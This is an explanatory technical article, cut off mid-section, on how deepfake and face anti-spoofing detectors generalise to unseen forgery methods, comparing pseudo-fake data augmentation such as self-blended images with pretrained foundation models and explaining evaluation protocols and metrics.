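# Detecting unseen attacks: data augmentation and pretrained foundation models compared

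## What an unseen attack is and how detectors are tested on it

Forgery detectors are programs that estimate whether a photograph, video or voice recording is genuine. Some protect the face checks that unlock phones or open bank accounts, and others screen pictures and clips that circulate online. Almost all of them are neural networks that developers train to separate real samples from forged ones, using labelled examples of each. A detector can be nearly flawless on forgeries from the tools that supplied its training examples but poor on forgeries from a new tool. An *unseen attack* is a forgery made by a method that contributed no samples to the detector's labelled training data.

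Researchers have two main remedies. One is *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of training samples so that the network trains on more variety than the original data contains. The other is to build the detector on a *foundation model*, a large model pretrained on broad data and reusable for many tasks. Published scores for the two are hard to compare because "unseen" can refer to several kinds of test, some of which include no new attack.

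### The attacks

Deepfakes, in the usual sense, start from footage of a real person. A face swap replaces the person's face with someone else's, reenactment changes the expression, and lip-sync tools redraw the mouth to match new audio. All three alter only a small region of the footage, which is why Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, consider them hard to detect. A fully generated image has no original, because a generator produces the whole frame, often from a text prompt.

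Presentation attacks happen in front of the camera, for example when someone holds up a printed photograph, plays a video on a tablet or wears a mask. The attacker usually aims to pass as another person, but the survey *Deep Learning for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2021) also counts disguises that hide the wearer's own identity, such as wigs and heavy makeup.

A morphed passport photograph mixes two people's faces so that a border gate will accept either of them as the holder. Synthetic speech imitates a person's voice, and is generated either from text or from a recording of another speaker. Adversarial perturbations are changes to pixels or sound, typically too small to notice, that an attacker computes to push a model towards the wrong answer. An attacker can add them to any of the other forgeries.

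### New cameras and new forgeries

A *domain* is a source of data with its own statistics, such as one dataset, camera, codec or recording setting. *Domain generalisation* means training on some domains to perform well on others whose data is unavailable during training. *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* (Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi, 2021) distinguishes it from domain adaptation, an easier problem in which training can use unlabelled samples from the target domain. A bank that plans to support a new phone can adapt its detector by filming volunteers with that phone, but it can't collect samples of an attack that hasn't been invented yet.

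That example contains two different changes, and benchmarks often mix them. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing*, write them as sets. Let $Z^s$ be the recording conditions in the training data and $Z^u$ those in use, and let $A^s$ and $A^u$ be the corresponding attack types. A new recording condition means

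$$Z^u \neq Z^s,$$

and a new attack method means

$$A^u \setminus A^s \neq \emptyset,$$

that is, at least one attack type in use never occurred in training. The usual names are covariate shift and semantic shift.

A detector trained on printed photographs and replayed videos may later encounter a new recording condition, a new attack, or both. The recording condition changes if the detector is moved from an office webcam to a phone outdoors, even when the prints and replays stay the same. A visitor wearing a silicone mask in front of the original webcam is a new attack. Jiang and colleagues tested both changes together by training on datasets that hold mainly prints and replays, then testing on a separately recorded dataset with 14 attack types, including mannequins, paper glasses and makeup.

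An earlier experiment comes close to separating the effect of new attack types from that of new recording conditions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing Using Only Real Face Images*, trained a detector on genuine faces only, which makes every attack unseen, and tested it on seven attack types from a dataset called WMCA. The average error was 4.16% when the genuine training faces came from WMCA itself and 15.18% when they came from another dataset. The attack types were equally new in both runs, so the recording conditions account for most of the difference. Error rose from zero to about 1% on paper masks, but from 5% to nearly 30% on replayed videos.

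The paper attributes the loss mainly to false alarms, meaning genuine faces that the detector rejects. Its tables make that doubtful, because the columns for false alarms and missed attacks may be swapped. The percentages in the false-alarm column move in steps whose size depends on the attack type, as they would if the column counted attacks. A swap would not change the average of the two rates.

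### Test protocols

Four protocols cover most published results.

| Protocol | Training data | Test data | Shift it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-dataset | One part of a dataset | Another part of the same dataset | Little of either |
| Cross-dataset | One or more datasets | A different dataset | Recording condition, plus attack method if the new dataset has new attacks |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | All datasets but one, in rotation | The remaining dataset | Same as cross-dataset |
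| Leave-one-attack-out | One dataset without one attack type, in rotation | The missing type, with real samples | Attack method |

Error rates depend heavily on the test protocol. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, many face detectors got below 5% error within a single dataset, even when the camera and lighting varied. Most exceeded 20% when trained on one dataset of prints and replays and tested on another with different lighting and camera resolution. Training on three datasets brought the best methods down to about 10%. Holding out one attack type within a single dataset also gave roughly 10% error, with wide variation between types. The survey uses a slightly different error measure for each protocol, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

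*Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, by Lorenz, George and Marcel, describes leave-one-dataset-out under the heading of unseen-attack testing, but the four standard datasets in that test contain only prints and replays. A detector that does well there has coped with a new camera rather than a new type of attack. *NAS-FAS* (2020) proposed a cross-dataset, cross-type protocol to test both at once. In the version that Yu and colleagues report, detectors train on flat attacks from two datasets and are tested on three-dimensional masks from two others. Recent detectors handled crude laboratory masks well and realistic ones badly.

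Deepfake research relies mostly on the cross-dataset test, which changes nearly everything at once. Yermakov and colleagues trained on 720 real videos from FaceForensics++ and four forged versions of each, made by four different methods, and tested on 14 other datasets released between 2019 and 2025. On a scale where 50% is chance, their three detectors scored 98% to 99% on FaceForensics++ and averaged 91% to 92% on the other datasets. On one 2025 dataset they scored between 78% and 79%. Nobody can tell how much of that drop comes from new footage and how much from new forgery tools, because each dataset has its own footage and tools. Another dataset may also include a tool that the training data already covered, and attacks made with that tool aren't unseen.

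Holding out an attack can also fail more subtly, when the held-out attack shares a *shortcut* with the training data. A shortcut is a cue that separates the classes in training but may be absent from new attacks, and the test cannot expose one that the held-out attack shares. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector trained on images from ten generators. When one generator at a time was left out, the area under the precision–recall curve was above 0.99 out of 1 in six of the ten rounds. The paper rejects this result because generators shared traces of the file format, and sibling models of the missing generator were still in training. With whole generator families held out, the detector scored between two and eight points below its validation score, a much more believable result that still shows real transfer.

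### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector returns a score, taken here to be higher for likelier attacks. To act on it, an operator needs a threshold $\tau$: anything at or above it counts as an attack. Let $M(\tau)$ be the share of attacks that fall below the threshold (missed attacks) and $F(\tau)$ the share of real samples at or above it (false alarms). Three measures recur in this literature:

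- AUROC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random real sample. Chance is 50%, and no threshold enters into it.
- EER, the equal error rate, is the error at the threshold where missed attacks and false alarms are equally frequent.
- ACER is the mean of the two error rates, $\tfrac{1}{2}\,(M(\tau)+F(\tau))$, at a threshold fixed in advance. Chance is again 50%.

For the last measure, it is important that the threshold is set in advance. Lorenz and colleagues follow the usual practice of finding the equal-error threshold on a development portion of the training dataset and applying it unchanged to the test data. Many cross-dataset papers call the same average the half total error rate, or HTER.

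An invented example shows how AUROC and ACER can diverge. Suppose a detector scores five real faces and five attacks from its home dataset, and the developer sets the threshold at 0.50. A new camera then raises every real face's score by 0.35 and leaves the attack scores unchanged.

| | Real faces | Attacks | AUROC | ACER at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home dataset | 0.05, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.37 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 100% | 0% |
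| New dataset | 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.72 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 96% | 40% |

On the new dataset there are 25 ways to pair an attack with a real face, and the attack scores higher in 24 of them, which gives an AUROC of 96%. The exception is an attack that scores 0.70 against a real face at 0.72. But four of the five real faces now score above the 0.50 threshold, so the false alarm rate is 80%. No attacks are missed, and the ACER, the mean of the two error rates, is 40%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. A threshold of 0.68 would have cut the ACER to 10%, and it would have performed exactly as well as 0.50 on the home data. The EER on the new data is 20%, at a threshold of 0.71, but finding that threshold requires labelled samples from the new camera.

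*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a video detector with an AUROC of roughly 80% to 85% on fake videos collected from the wild, but the detector caught only 24% of the fakes when its threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms. Its counterpart for still images, with an AUROC of around 90%, caught 58%.

A detector's threshold also depends on the data used to set it. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested twelve detectors on ordinary smartphone photographs, with 9,115 photographs for most detectors. One detector, UnivFD, labelled 0.2% of the photographs fake when its equal-error threshold was set on older generated images, and 39.1% when it was set on a modern collection. The threshold was only part of the problem here, since no detector exceeded an AUROC of 62.4% on the modern collection. The photographs came mostly from older phones, so the study provides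 little evidence about current cameras.

*Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, 2026) finds that detectors of generated images also often pass fakes as real after a shift, and that adjusting their outputs afterwards recovers much of the accuracy without retraining or labels. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) needed about 100 labelled frames to make a detector's stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. This is adaptation, because the frames came from the target dataset. Calibration alone also doesn't ensure detection, since a detector that always outputs the overall share of fakes is perfectly calibrated but can't tell fake from real.

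### Three ways to perturb training data

*Nuisance augmentation* alters an image without changing its label. A developer compresses or blurs real and fake images alike, so that image quality is no longer a useful clue for telling them apart. Yermakov and colleagues use flips, small geometric distortions, blur, colour changes and JPEG compression. This method is naturally suited to preparing a detector for new recording conditions.

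A comparison between data augmentation and foundation models can mislead if the augmentation is weak, as earlier comparisons in object recognition did. Cappio Borlino and colleagues restyled training images to match other training images, then tested on a visual style absent from training. The restyled images raised a plain classifier's average accuracy from 78.5% to 84.3%. Four specialised generalisation methods given the same images all scored lower than the plain classifier. They had previously appeared better because they were compared with a classifier that used weaker augmentation.

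In *attack simulation*, the developer alters a real sample to imitate an attack and changes its label to "attack". The result is called a *pseudo-fake*. Self-blended images, which combine two altered copies of one face, are a well-known kind. Jiang and colleagues (2025) mention earlier work that adds blur and moiré patterns to faces as signs of spoofing. The same operations can also be used without changing the label. If blurred faces stay labelled "real", the network learns to ignore blur instead of looking for it.

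*Adversarial training* lets the current state of the model pick the perturbation. For each training sample, an algorithm searches for a small change that makes the model's error as large as possible, keeps the label, and trains on the result. The standard purpose is defence against adversarial perturbations. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, stretched the idea to new domains by solving

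$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\ell$ for its loss on a sample $X$ with label $Y$, and $P_0$ for the training distribution. The model must do well on the worst distribution $P$ within distance $\rho$ of $P_0$. Volpi and colleagues measure that distance using the network's internal features, so an altered image can be close to the original even if its pixels differ a lot.

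The formula limits the method in two ways. First, the protection extends only to distance $\rho$ from the training data, and nobody knows in advance how far away the next domain will be. The paper's workaround is to train several models with different distances and use whichever is most confident on a given sample. Second, the distance between samples with different labels is infinite, so the procedure can never turn a real face into a new kind of fake and only prepares a model for unfamiliar versions of what the training data already contain.

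### Foundation models and the meaning of "unseen"

A foundation model gets most of its training before it is adapted to detect forgeries. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions on 400 million pairs from the web. Meta's DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without captions, and its successor DINOv3 from a collection more than ten times larger. A detector reuses the model's *encoder*, which turns an image or sound into a vector of features.

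The lightest way to use one is a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on the features of a frozen encoder. In the benchmark by Lorenz and colleagues, the probe computes $p=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b)$, where $h$ is the feature vector and $\sigma$ converts the result into the probability that the face is genuine. Training changes only $w$ and $b$, which contain at most a few thousand parameters, while the encoders have up to eight billion. *LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, goes further and fine-tunes the model by training small matrices added to its frozen weights.

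Pretraining makes it harder to establish that an attack is unseen. A developer who trains a network from scratch can list every training sample, but nobody outside OpenAI can search CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs for photographs of silicone masks, because the company never released them. If a CLIP-based detector's labelled data contains no masks, a mask counts as an unseen attack, even though pictures of masks, with captions naming them, may have helped shape the detector's features. Dates settle some cases, because CLIP appeared in 2021 and its pretraining data can't include the output of generators invented afterwards. DINOv3 was released in 2025, so its date rules out far fewer generators.

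Prior knowledge can also enter as text. The 2025 detector by Jiang and colleagues, which uses CLIP, was trained without attack images but with 21 written descriptions of properties such as material, surface texture and reflections. Removing the prompts built from these descriptions raised its error on silicone masks only slightly, from 4.79% to 5.24%. The experiment can't show how much CLIP had already learned about masks.

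## Simulating attacks by altering real samples

FaceForensics++ contains videos forged with four tools. Deepfakes and FaceSwap replace a person's face, while Face2Face and NeuralTextures change the expression. *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) reports how well a detector trained on one tool's forgeries detects those made with the others. Xception, a standard image classifier, was trained on real videos and Deepfakes forgeries. It reached an AUROC of 99.4% on further Deepfakes videos, but 80.4% on NeuralTextures, 75.1% on Face2Face and 49.1%, no better than guessing, on FaceSwap.

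All four tools worked from the same original videos, so new cameras or lighting can't explain the drop. The likelier cause is that training reduces a network's errors on the labelled examples using any cue that separates real from fake. Forgery tools leave their own marks, such as the faint regular patterns some generators produce when they enlarge an image. If every training fake contains the same mark, the network can bring its error almost to zero by relying on it, and the remaining error is too small for the network to learn much else.

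Even a large pretrained image encoder can still generalize poorly to other datasets. In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one on the fakes in DeepSpeak v2, a recent dataset, and it averaged only 67.6% on other datasets. When they replaced the fakes with altered copies of the dataset's real videos, the average rose to 90.0%. The same replacement on FaceForensics++ made little difference, with the average going from 88.8% to 87.6%.

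Those altered copies are pseudo-fakes, and they take the forgery tool out of the training data. If $a$ is a random alteration of a real image $x$, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),\text{real})+\ell(f(a(x)),\text{attack})\big],$$

where $f$ is the detector, $\ell$ its loss on one sample and $Q$ the distribution from which the program draws alterations. No forgery tool appears in the formula. Everything that this training teaches the detector about attacks comes through $Q$, which the developer chooses. If each pseudo-fake also shares its person, background and lighting with a real sample, none of these can become a shortcut.

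### Pasting in another person's face

According to the Face X-ray paper, a typical face manipulation tool finds the face, synthesises a new one, and blends it into the original frame. The synthesis differs from tool to tool, but the blending is much the same in most of them, so the team made pseudo-fakes that reproduce only the blending.

For each real face, their program searches a random subset of the other training videos for the 100 faces with the most similar landmarks (the coordinates of points such as the corners of the eyes and the line of the jaw). It picks one at random, matches its average colour to that of the first face, and blends it in through a soft-edged mask with a randomly distorted outline. Both parts of the result come from genuine footage, so it contains no generator pattern for a detector to learn, only a seam between two pictures with different sensor noise and compression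 histories.

The detector first draws a map of that seam and then classifies the image from the map. If $M$ is the mask, with values between 0 and 1, the correct map is

$$B = 4M(1-M).$$

The map is zero where a pixel comes entirely from one picture and peaks at 1 where the two pictures contribute equally. For a real image, the map is zero everywhere.

Trained with these pseudo-fakes as its only attack samples, the detector scored between 98.1% and 99.2% on each of the four tools, including 98.2% on FaceSwap. It scored much lower outside FaceForensics++, at 71.2% on a preview of the Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset and 74.8% on an early version of Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity face swaps with fewer visible flaws. Adding the FaceForensics++ forgeries to the training data raised both scores to about 81%.

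### Self-blended images, step by step

Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, saw a weakness in the choice of a second person. Two faces with similar landmarks may still fit together badly, and a badly fitting face is an easy example that teaches the network little. They also expected forgery tools to improve until a synthesised face closely matched the frame around it. Their pseudo-fakes therefore blend a face with a slightly altered copy of itself:

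1. The program copies one real image twice. The *source* copy will supply the face and the *target* copy its surroundings.
2. It picks one of the two copies at random and changes its colour and frequency content. The colour changes are random shifts in the red, green and blue values, hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. For the frequency change, the program either sharpens the copy or lowers its resolution, which removes fine detail.
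3. It resizes the source by separate random factors for height and width, then shifts it by a random distance. The facial features in the two copies no longer line up exactly.
4. It builds the mask $M$ from 81 facial landmarks. The program distorts their positions, takes the smallest convex shape that encloses them, and gives this shape the same resizing and shift as the source. An elastic distortion bends the outline and two rounds of blurring soften it. Between the rounds, the program sets every value below 1 to zero, so the mask shrinks if the first blur is wider than the second and grows if it is narrower.
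5. It multiplies the mask by a blend strength $r$, drawn from the list 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1, 1. Half of all samples therefore get the full strength, and in the rest the target shows through the pasted face.
6. It combines the copies, pixel by pixel:

$$I = M\cdot I_{\text{source}} + (1-M)\cdot I_{\text{target}}.$$

The real sample in each pair is the target copy, which may differ from the original photograph. If step 2 changed the target's colour, the real sample has that altered colour too. A colour shift across the whole picture therefore doesn't indicate forgery, and only a mismatch within the picture distinguishes the two classes. Both samples in a pair also go through the same nuisance augmentation, including JPEG compression. The method doesn't search for a matching face, so the computation needed to make a sample doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

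### Two pixels at the edge of the mask

Subtracting the target from both sides of the blending formula gives

$$I - I_{\text{target}} = M\,(I_{\text{source}} - I_{\text{target}}).$$

The pseudo-fake differs from its real counterpart only where the mask is above zero and the two copies differ. In an invented example, the edge of the mask falls between two neighbouring skin pixels on a grey scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Step 2 has made the source 20 levels brighter, and the example ignores the resizing and the blur for now.

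| | Pixel inside the mask | Pixel outside the mask | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target copy | 120 | 122 | 2 |
| Source copy | 140 | 142 | 2 |
| Blend at full strength | 140 | 122 | 18 |
| Blend at strength 0.25 | 125 | 122 | 3 |

At full strength the inner pixel becomes $1\times140+0\times120=140$, and the outer one $0\times142+1\times122=122$. Neighbours that differed by 2 levels now differ by 18, and a similar jump appears all along the outline of the mask. At a strength of 0.25 the inner pixel becomes $0.25\times140+0.75\times120=125$, so the difference is only 3 levels. Blurring the mask also makes the edge harder to find, because it spreads the jump over several pixels. If $M$ falls through 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 over four pixels, the extra brightness falls through 20, 16, 4 and 0.

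A jump in brightness is a weak clue by itself, because a shadow or a hairline can also produce one. The frequency change leaves a second clue. Suppose the skin pixels in both copies have the values 118, 124, 117, 125, and lowering the source's resolution replaces each pair of pixels with its average. The source's values become 121, 121, 121, 121. Average brightness is the same on both sides of the mask's edge, but the fine texture stops there.

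### The 2022 results

Shiohara and Yamasaki trained an EfficientNet-b4 image classifier on 720 real videos from FaceForensics++ and on self-blended versions of them. They used no forgeries made with any tool, even to choose among versions of the trained model. However, the classifier started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

The detector reached an AUROC of 93.18% on Celeb-DF-v2, compared with 90.03% for the best earlier result in the paper's comparison. On the full Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset (DFDC), it scored 72.42%, just above the previous best of 71.00%. Many DFDC videos have heavy compression, reduced resolution or added noise, all of which can hide a faint seam.

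Comparisons with earlier papers don't separate the effect of the pseudo-fakes from that of the network. A fairer test in the paper's appendix uses EfficientNet-b4 throughout and changes only the pseudo-fakes. Shiohara and Yamasaki re-implemented the Face X-ray recipe for the first row of the table below, and added their own colour and frequency changes to it for the second. The scores are AUROC in per cent. DFD is a Google dataset filmed with paid actors, and FFIW consists of YouTube videos that often show several people.

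| Pseudo-fakes in training | Celeb-DF-v2 | DFD | DFDC | DFDC preview | FFIW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's face | 69.40 | 97.50 | 66.55 | 68.71 | 85.69 |
| Another person's face, plus colour and frequency changes | 78.99 | 99.04 | 71.98 | 74.25 | 83.14 |
| Self-blended face | 93.18 | 97.56 | 72.42 | 86.15 | 84.83 |

Blending a face with itself made a large difference on Celeb-DF-v2 and the DFDC preview but almost no difference on the other three datasets. One of the older methods did slightly better on DFD and FFIW.

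The results of the paper's ablations, which remove one step at a time, are just as uneven. Without the colour and frequency changes, the score on Celeb-DF-v2 fell from 93.18% to 70.68%, but the score on FFIW rose from 84.83% to 88.31%. Without the resizing and shifting, both fell, to 85.28% and 74.69%. Shiohara and Yamasaki conclude that different clues work on different datasets because the datasets' makers produced the fakes in different ways. A developer who tuned the method on FFIW alone might have dropped the colour and frequency changes, despite their large benefit on Celeb-DF-v2.

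The choice of real training videos also matters. On the DFDC preview, the detector scored 88.70% when its real training faces came from that dataset and 78.91% when they came from FFIW, although FFIW supplied almost ten times as many videos. Neither version trained on any forgeries. Pseudo-fakes cover new attacks, but they do little for a detector whose real training videos differ from the real videos it has to judge.

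These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *TwinD*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) ran the released self-blending detector on 19 datasets, where it averaged 74.4%. They used the same face crops for every detector they compared. On the ten datasets in which every fake has a face blended into a real frame, it averaged 86.3%, with scores from 63.1% to 99.8%. It scored 87.5% on Celeb-DF-v2, almost six points below the original figure. Their own detector did best, averaging 96.3% over all 19 datasets.

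### Simpler masks and finer frequencies

The face-shaped mask in the 2022 method turned out to be unnecessary. Yermakov and colleagues replaced it with a round blob near the middle of the crop, which needs no landmarks. They change the contrast and hue of one copy of the image, halve its resolution and enlarge it again, then blend the two copies with a shift of at most 1.8% of the crop. When they used the original self-blended images instead of these *blob twins*, the average on the ten blending datasets dropped by 0.9 points, from 97.9%. The detector also trained on other kinds of fakes in both runs, which probably narrowed the gap. Even so, the experiment suggests that the mismatch across the edge matters more than whether the edge follows the face.

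Other work has made the masks more elaborate. The method in *Explainable Deepfake Detection with RL Enhanced Self-Blended Images* (2026) can limit the alteration to one eye, the nose or the mouth, and applies each change at one of three strengths.

In *FreqBlender*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection, that blending pixels can imitate the look of a forged face without matching the frequency content of real forgeries. They analysed images with the discrete cosine transform, which represents each as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to pixel-sized detail. Earlier studies had located the traces of forgery mainly in the finest detail. Li and colleagues argue that this impression came from plotting the spectrum on a logarithmic scale, which shrinks the differences at lower frequencies.

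Li and colleagues divide the spectrum into three bands. With the horizontal and vertical frequencies $x$ and $y$ each scaled from 0 to 1, the band with $x+y$ below 1/16 holds the general appearance of the face. The band between 1/16 and 1/2 holds structure, such as contours, and the rest is mostly noise. They expected the traces of forgery to be in the structural band.

Fixed boundaries don't suit every face, so a small network learns to set them for each image. Nobody can label the correct boundaries, so the training relies on indirect checks. A face recognition model should still identify the person from the first band alone. A deepfake detector should classify a real face as fake once it contains a fake's structural band. Removing the noise band should hardly change the picture, and the three bands should stay near their initial boundaries and together cover the whole spectrum.

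To make a pseudo-fake, the program keeps the appearance and noise bands of a real face and inserts the structural band of a fake one. With $\phi$ for the transform and $D$ for the share of each frequency that the network assigns to a band, the result is

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(x_{\text{real}})\,(D_{\text{appearance}}+D_{\text{noise}}) + \phi(x_{\text{fake}})\,D_{\text{structure}}\big).$$

The method takes the structural band from a self-blended image, so it builds on the 2022 self-blending method. It scored 94.59% on Celeb-DF-v2 and 74.59% on DFDC, and it beat Li and colleagues' own rerun of self-blended images by 0.15 to 2.5 points across four datasets. When they took the band from actual forgeries instead, the Celeb-DF-v2 score fell to 75.79%. They attribute this difference to the greater variety of self-blended images.

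The paper classes the method as one that trains on real faces only. This is true of the final detector, but forgeries helped shape the band-splitting network. The network's initial limits came from comparing real faces with fakes from the four FaceForensics++ tools, and one of its checks uses a deepfake detector trained on real and fake faces.

### Mismatched sound and picture

In a video of someone talking, a mismatch between speech and lip movements can also reveal a fake. *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-visual Pseudo-fakes* (Wei and Li, 2026) extends self-blending to video with sound. Its method, AVPF, takes genuine videos and disturbs their timing in three ways.

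One operation changes only the picture, blending each face within a window of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds with the same face two frames earlier or later. A second changes only the sound, blending the soundtrack with a copy shifted by 0.02 to 0.05 seconds. Both imitate forgeries in which the attacker altered only one of the two streams. The third operation imitates forgeries that alter both together, where lips and speech may still agree. It replaces a single frame and its sound with a similar-looking moment from half a second to a second away in the same video, so sound and picture still match but both make a small jump in time.

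The detector builds on AV-HuBERT, a model pretrained on speech and lip movements. It averaged 94.9% on three datasets, FakeAVCeleb, AV-Deepfake1M and AVLips. AVH-Align, an earlier detector that uses the same encoder and also trains only on genuine videos, but without pseudo-fakes, averaged 88.2%. Since the encoder is the same, the pseudo-fakes could plausibly explain the gain, although the two detectors also differ in what they train the model to do.

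Shifting the picture by one or three frames instead of two lowered performance by about two points, and longer shifts in the sound lowered it by more than three. Wei and Li suggest that very small shifts leave too faint a trace, while large ones may disrupt useful timing information. The paper compares these settings on the same three datasets that supply the 94.9% average, so that average may be slightly too high.

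Each operation also helped against particular forgeries. Without the splicing step, the score on AV-Deepfake1M fell from 89.2% to 79.5%, while FakeAVCeleb stayed at about 98%. Without the picture shifts, the average over the three datasets fell to 81.2%. On TalkingHeadBench, a set of forgeries from newer diffusion-based generators, the full method reached only 77.8%. AVH-Align scored 28.5%, far below chance, so by its measure sound and picture usually matched better in the fakes than in the genuine videos.

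### Choosing the trace in advance

All these methods require the designer to know in advance which trace future attacks will leave, but not which tool will produce it. This is a great advantage, because a detector trained on seams can detect fakes made by a face-swapping program written years later, if that program also leaves seams. If a new attack leaves none of the simulated traces, training on more pseudo-fakes of the same kind won't help.

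Li and colleagues write that FreqBlender inherits the assumption that attackers forge faces by swapping them. The Face X-ray paper warns that its method may fail on images with no blending step, and Shiohara and Yamasaki measured such a failure, an AUROC of 69.11% on faces produced entirely by a generator. Developers in neighbouring fields make similar assumptions when they simulate attacks by painting screen patterns onto a face, morphing a passport photograph with an altered copy of itself, or passing a real frame through part of a generator.

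In *SAVe*, Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues (2026) trained three detectors on self-blended images that altered the whole face, the lips or the lower face. On FakeAVCeleb, each detector scored at least 96% against every method that altered the picture. They scored only 46%, 52% and 53% against cloned voices laid over real video, because the frames had not been altered. A separate check on whether lips and speech agreed scored 99% on those clips. However, when its training videos came from another dataset, this check scored only 69% on face swaps, which can leave the timing of the lips intact.

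Even designers who expect the right attack may simulate it on the wrong part of the face. Face swaps replace the whole face, but when Shahzad and colleagues took their real training videos from a different dataset, the detector trained on whole-face blends scored 67% on FakeAVCeleb's face swaps, while the one trained on lips-only blends scored 93%. They suggest that cues around the mouth depend less on the overall look of a particular dataset.

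## Why training on one perturbation may not protect against another

A developer who simulates attacks has to guess which traces future attacks will leave. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the alterations that the current model handles worst, but only within limits that the developer sets, so the developer still has to guess. Volpi and colleagues state these limits explicitly in their worst-case objective.

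### What a worst-case guarantee covers

Their training keeps the model's average loss low on the worst distribution within distance $\rho$ of the training data, but gives no guarantee for distributions farther away. The distance is the smallest average change needed to turn one distribution into the other without changing any labels, where the change to a sample is half the squared distance between its old and new feature vectors.

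No program can search through every distribution, so the method replaces the fixed limit with a price. For a training image $x_0$ with label $y$, it looks for an altered image $x$ that makes

$$\ell(\theta;(x,y))-\gamma\,c(x,x_0)$$

as large as possible. Here $\ell$ is the loss of a model with weights $\theta$, $c$ is the cost of the move and $\gamma$ is the price per unit. A high price keeps the altered image close to the original. The program trains the network for a while, then changes each image in small steps that raise this quantity. It adds the altered images to the training data under their original labels and repeats the cycle with the updated network. Small steps can miss the worst image, so in practice the guarantee is only approximate even inside the limit.

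Volpi and colleagues tried this on digit recognition, training on 10,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits from MNIST. The table gives percentage accuracy after four rounds of adding images, with the penalty set to 1.

| Test data | Ordinary training | With hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers in street photographs (SVHN) | 28.3 | 33.5 |
| MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M) | 54.8 | 58.4 |
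| Computer-generated digits (SYN) | 40.6 | 44.1 |
| Handwritten digits from post (USPS) | 78.9 | 76.8 |

Accuracy rose by three to five points on the three datasets that look least like MNIST, though the network still misread two thirds of the house numbers. Accuracy fell slightly on USPS, which closely resembles MNIST. The paper suggests that the search for hard examples never reached images like those in USPS.

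In a second experiment, a network labelled the parts of simulated street scenes, and the effect also depended on the training data. The hard examples improved results in all ten test conditions when the network was trained on night-time motorway scenes, but worsened results in nine of the ten when it was trained on spring scenes from a simulated city.

### A detector with two cues

An invented example shows what happens when a new attack lies outside the simulated set. Every image has a seam score, which measures the cue that blending detectors use, and a decoder-trace score, which measures the traces that a generator's decoder leaves in the pixels. Among real images, the two scores are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The developer's pseudo-fakes raise the average seam score to 2 and leave the decoder-trace score unchanged.

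The decoder-trace score has the same distribution in both classes, so it can't help to separate them. The best detector for this training data ignores it and ranks images by the seam score alone. The difference between a random pseudo-fake's seam score and a random real image's has mean 2 and variance 2, which gives

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 92\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Now suppose a new attack generates the whole image. It leaves the seam score at 0 and raises the decoder-trace score to 2. The new fakes have exactly the same seam scores as real images, so the AUROC is 50%. With a threshold at a seam score of 1, the detector misses 16% of the pseudo-fakes and 84% of the new attacks.

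Stronger seams in the training data wouldn't help detect the new attack. If the pseudo-fakes raised the seam score by 4, the AUROC would be 99.8% on them but still 50% on the new attack.

Making $\rho$ large enough to include the new attack gives no useful guarantee against it. Take the two scores as the features and suppose that half the training images are real. Turning the pseudo-fakes into the new attack means lowering one score by 2 and raising the other by 2. This counts as 4 per fake toward the limit $\rho$, or 2 on average over all images, so $\rho$ would have to be at least 2. But raising every real image's seam score by 1 and lowering every pseudo-fake's by 1 counts as ½ on average, and it makes the two classes coincide. So once $\rho$ is at least ½, the worst case includes data on which no detector can do better than chance.

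A foundation model changes the result in this example only if it changes the features. Suppose a pretrained encoder outputs both scores separately. A linear probe trained on the seam pseudo-fakes will still give the decoder trace a weight of about zero. If the encoder instead outputs only the sum of the two scores, as a general sign that something is wrong with the image, the same training gives an AUROC of 84% on both attacks. That is eight points lower on the attack used in training and 34 points higher on the unseen one. Pretraining can therefore help with unseen attacks if it produces features that respond to several kinds of forgery.

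### Noise, blur and other corruptions

Object recognition offers more controlled evidence than forgery detection, because researchers can apply each distortion separately to the same pictures. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions. The networks sorted pictures into 16 categories, so random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

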